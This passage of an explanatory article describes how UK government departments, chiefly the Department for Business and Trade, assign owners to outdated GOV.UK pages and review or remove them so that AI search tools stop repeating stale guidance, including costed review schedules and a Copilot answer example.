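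Di Tunno and Starr, who work at the Department for Business and Trade (DBT), say that hardly anyone would once have found such a page. AI search tools look for text that fits a narrow question, so an old page about a special case can now displace an accurate general one. Review of the main page hadn't failed, and more checking there would not have prevented the mistake.

British policy also encourages this kind of reuse. Government Communications lets AI companies' crawlers read its campaign websites so that trusted information reaches people through AI search. This is sensible, because blocking the crawlers would leave the tools to rely on worse sources. But the crawlers collect whatever is there, and the Department for Business and Trade's *How AI-ready content can boost policy effectiveness* (2025) points out that software can't necessarily tell whether a page is current.

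Someone has to keep each page current, but it can be hard to find out who is responsible. Wilson (2026), in *Content isn't static*, describes a review of pages that carried the Department for Business and Trade's tag and had been flagged for attention. The tag often didn't identify the team responsible, especially after government reorganisations had moved work between departments. Wilson searched the pages' publishing history, subjects and older tags for likely owners. Many of the people Wilson contacted recognised the topic but not the page.

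Deciding to remove a page was the hardest part. Staff hesitated to delete pages they hadn't written because they couldn't find out why the pages existed, so the pages stayed online by default. This was understandable, because officials will hear about it if they delete a page someone needs, but probably won't if they leave an outdated one online.

In Wilson's solution, the policy team decides whether to update or remove a page, and the content team makes sure that the decision gets made and carried out. This is better than making content designers responsible for everything, because they can see that a page is five years old but may not know whether a fee it lists has changed. The owner can be a team instead of a named person, which helps when people change jobs.

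DBT began its clean-up with pages that nobody was likely to defend. Staff looked for guidance that had no current owner, had not changed in five years and had attracted fewer than 11 views in that time. They immediately found 150 such pages and redirected them. They had considered adding a banner to mark the pages as withdrawn, but people in user research had skipped over such banners, and AI tools might have kept using the text.

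GOV.UK had about 700,000 pages in February 2024, so 150 is roughly one in 4,700. The criteria also leave out the most harmful cases, such as an outdated page that still has thousands of readers or one whose nominal owner never looks at it. Press releases are another source of old figures. Di Tunno wrote in reply to a reader's comment that AI tools sometimes take numbers from a press release after the main guidance has changed. An old press release records what the government announced at the time, so a department can't sensibly rewrite it, but the department can add a link to the current rules.

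For other pages, DBT is testing a plan to have the responsible departments and regulators review the text at least every six months. A box on the page shows that someone has reviewed it and when the next review is due. Everyone in the user research so far said the box made them more likely to use and trust the page. That makes an honest review more important, because if someone updated the date without reading the page, users would trust the page without good reason.

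If a department reviewed 2,000 pages twice a year and each review took half an hour, it would need 2,000 hours a year. At five hours of review a day, that is 400 reviewer-days, or about two full-time staff. Removing duplicate pages first reduces the work. Government Digital Service's *Help users prepare for change* advises staff to do this before they add news of a policy change, because several similar pages can leave readers unsure which to believe.

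It is too early to know how much this improves AI tools' answers. In the one example Di Tunno gives, Microsoft's Copilot had wrongly stated that every holiday home to let must have an energy rating of E or higher. After DBT published a page that brought the relevant rules together, Copilot answered more accurately that the requirement depended on several factors. A single comparison can't show that the new page caused the improvement, since Copilot may also have changed. DBT plans to buy software that tracks how AI tools use its pages, which should provide better evidence.

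Settling ownership before publication is much easier than tracing it years later. Essex County Council's *Publishing checklist* requires every page to have an assigned subject expert and a review date before it goes live. According to Government Digital Service's *Detailed guides*, which covers the page type that departments use for grant applications, Whitehall Publisher can email a reminder on a chosen date. The system can also update contact details automatically when someone edits a central directory. The directory therefore needs an owner too, because one wrong phone number would appear on every page that uses it.

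In the invented case, the agency would record the grant team as the page's owner and schedule a review each January, when the amounts may change. Any change to the regulations would trigger an earlier review. If a reorganisation dissolved the team, its successor would have 30 days to accept the page. If it had not accepted by then, the agency would replace the text with a short notice and a phone number, since having to call is better for applicants than following an outdated rule.

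The agency would still keep the old text in its archive, because a tenant whose application it refused in March may need to prove in June what was on the page the day they applied.
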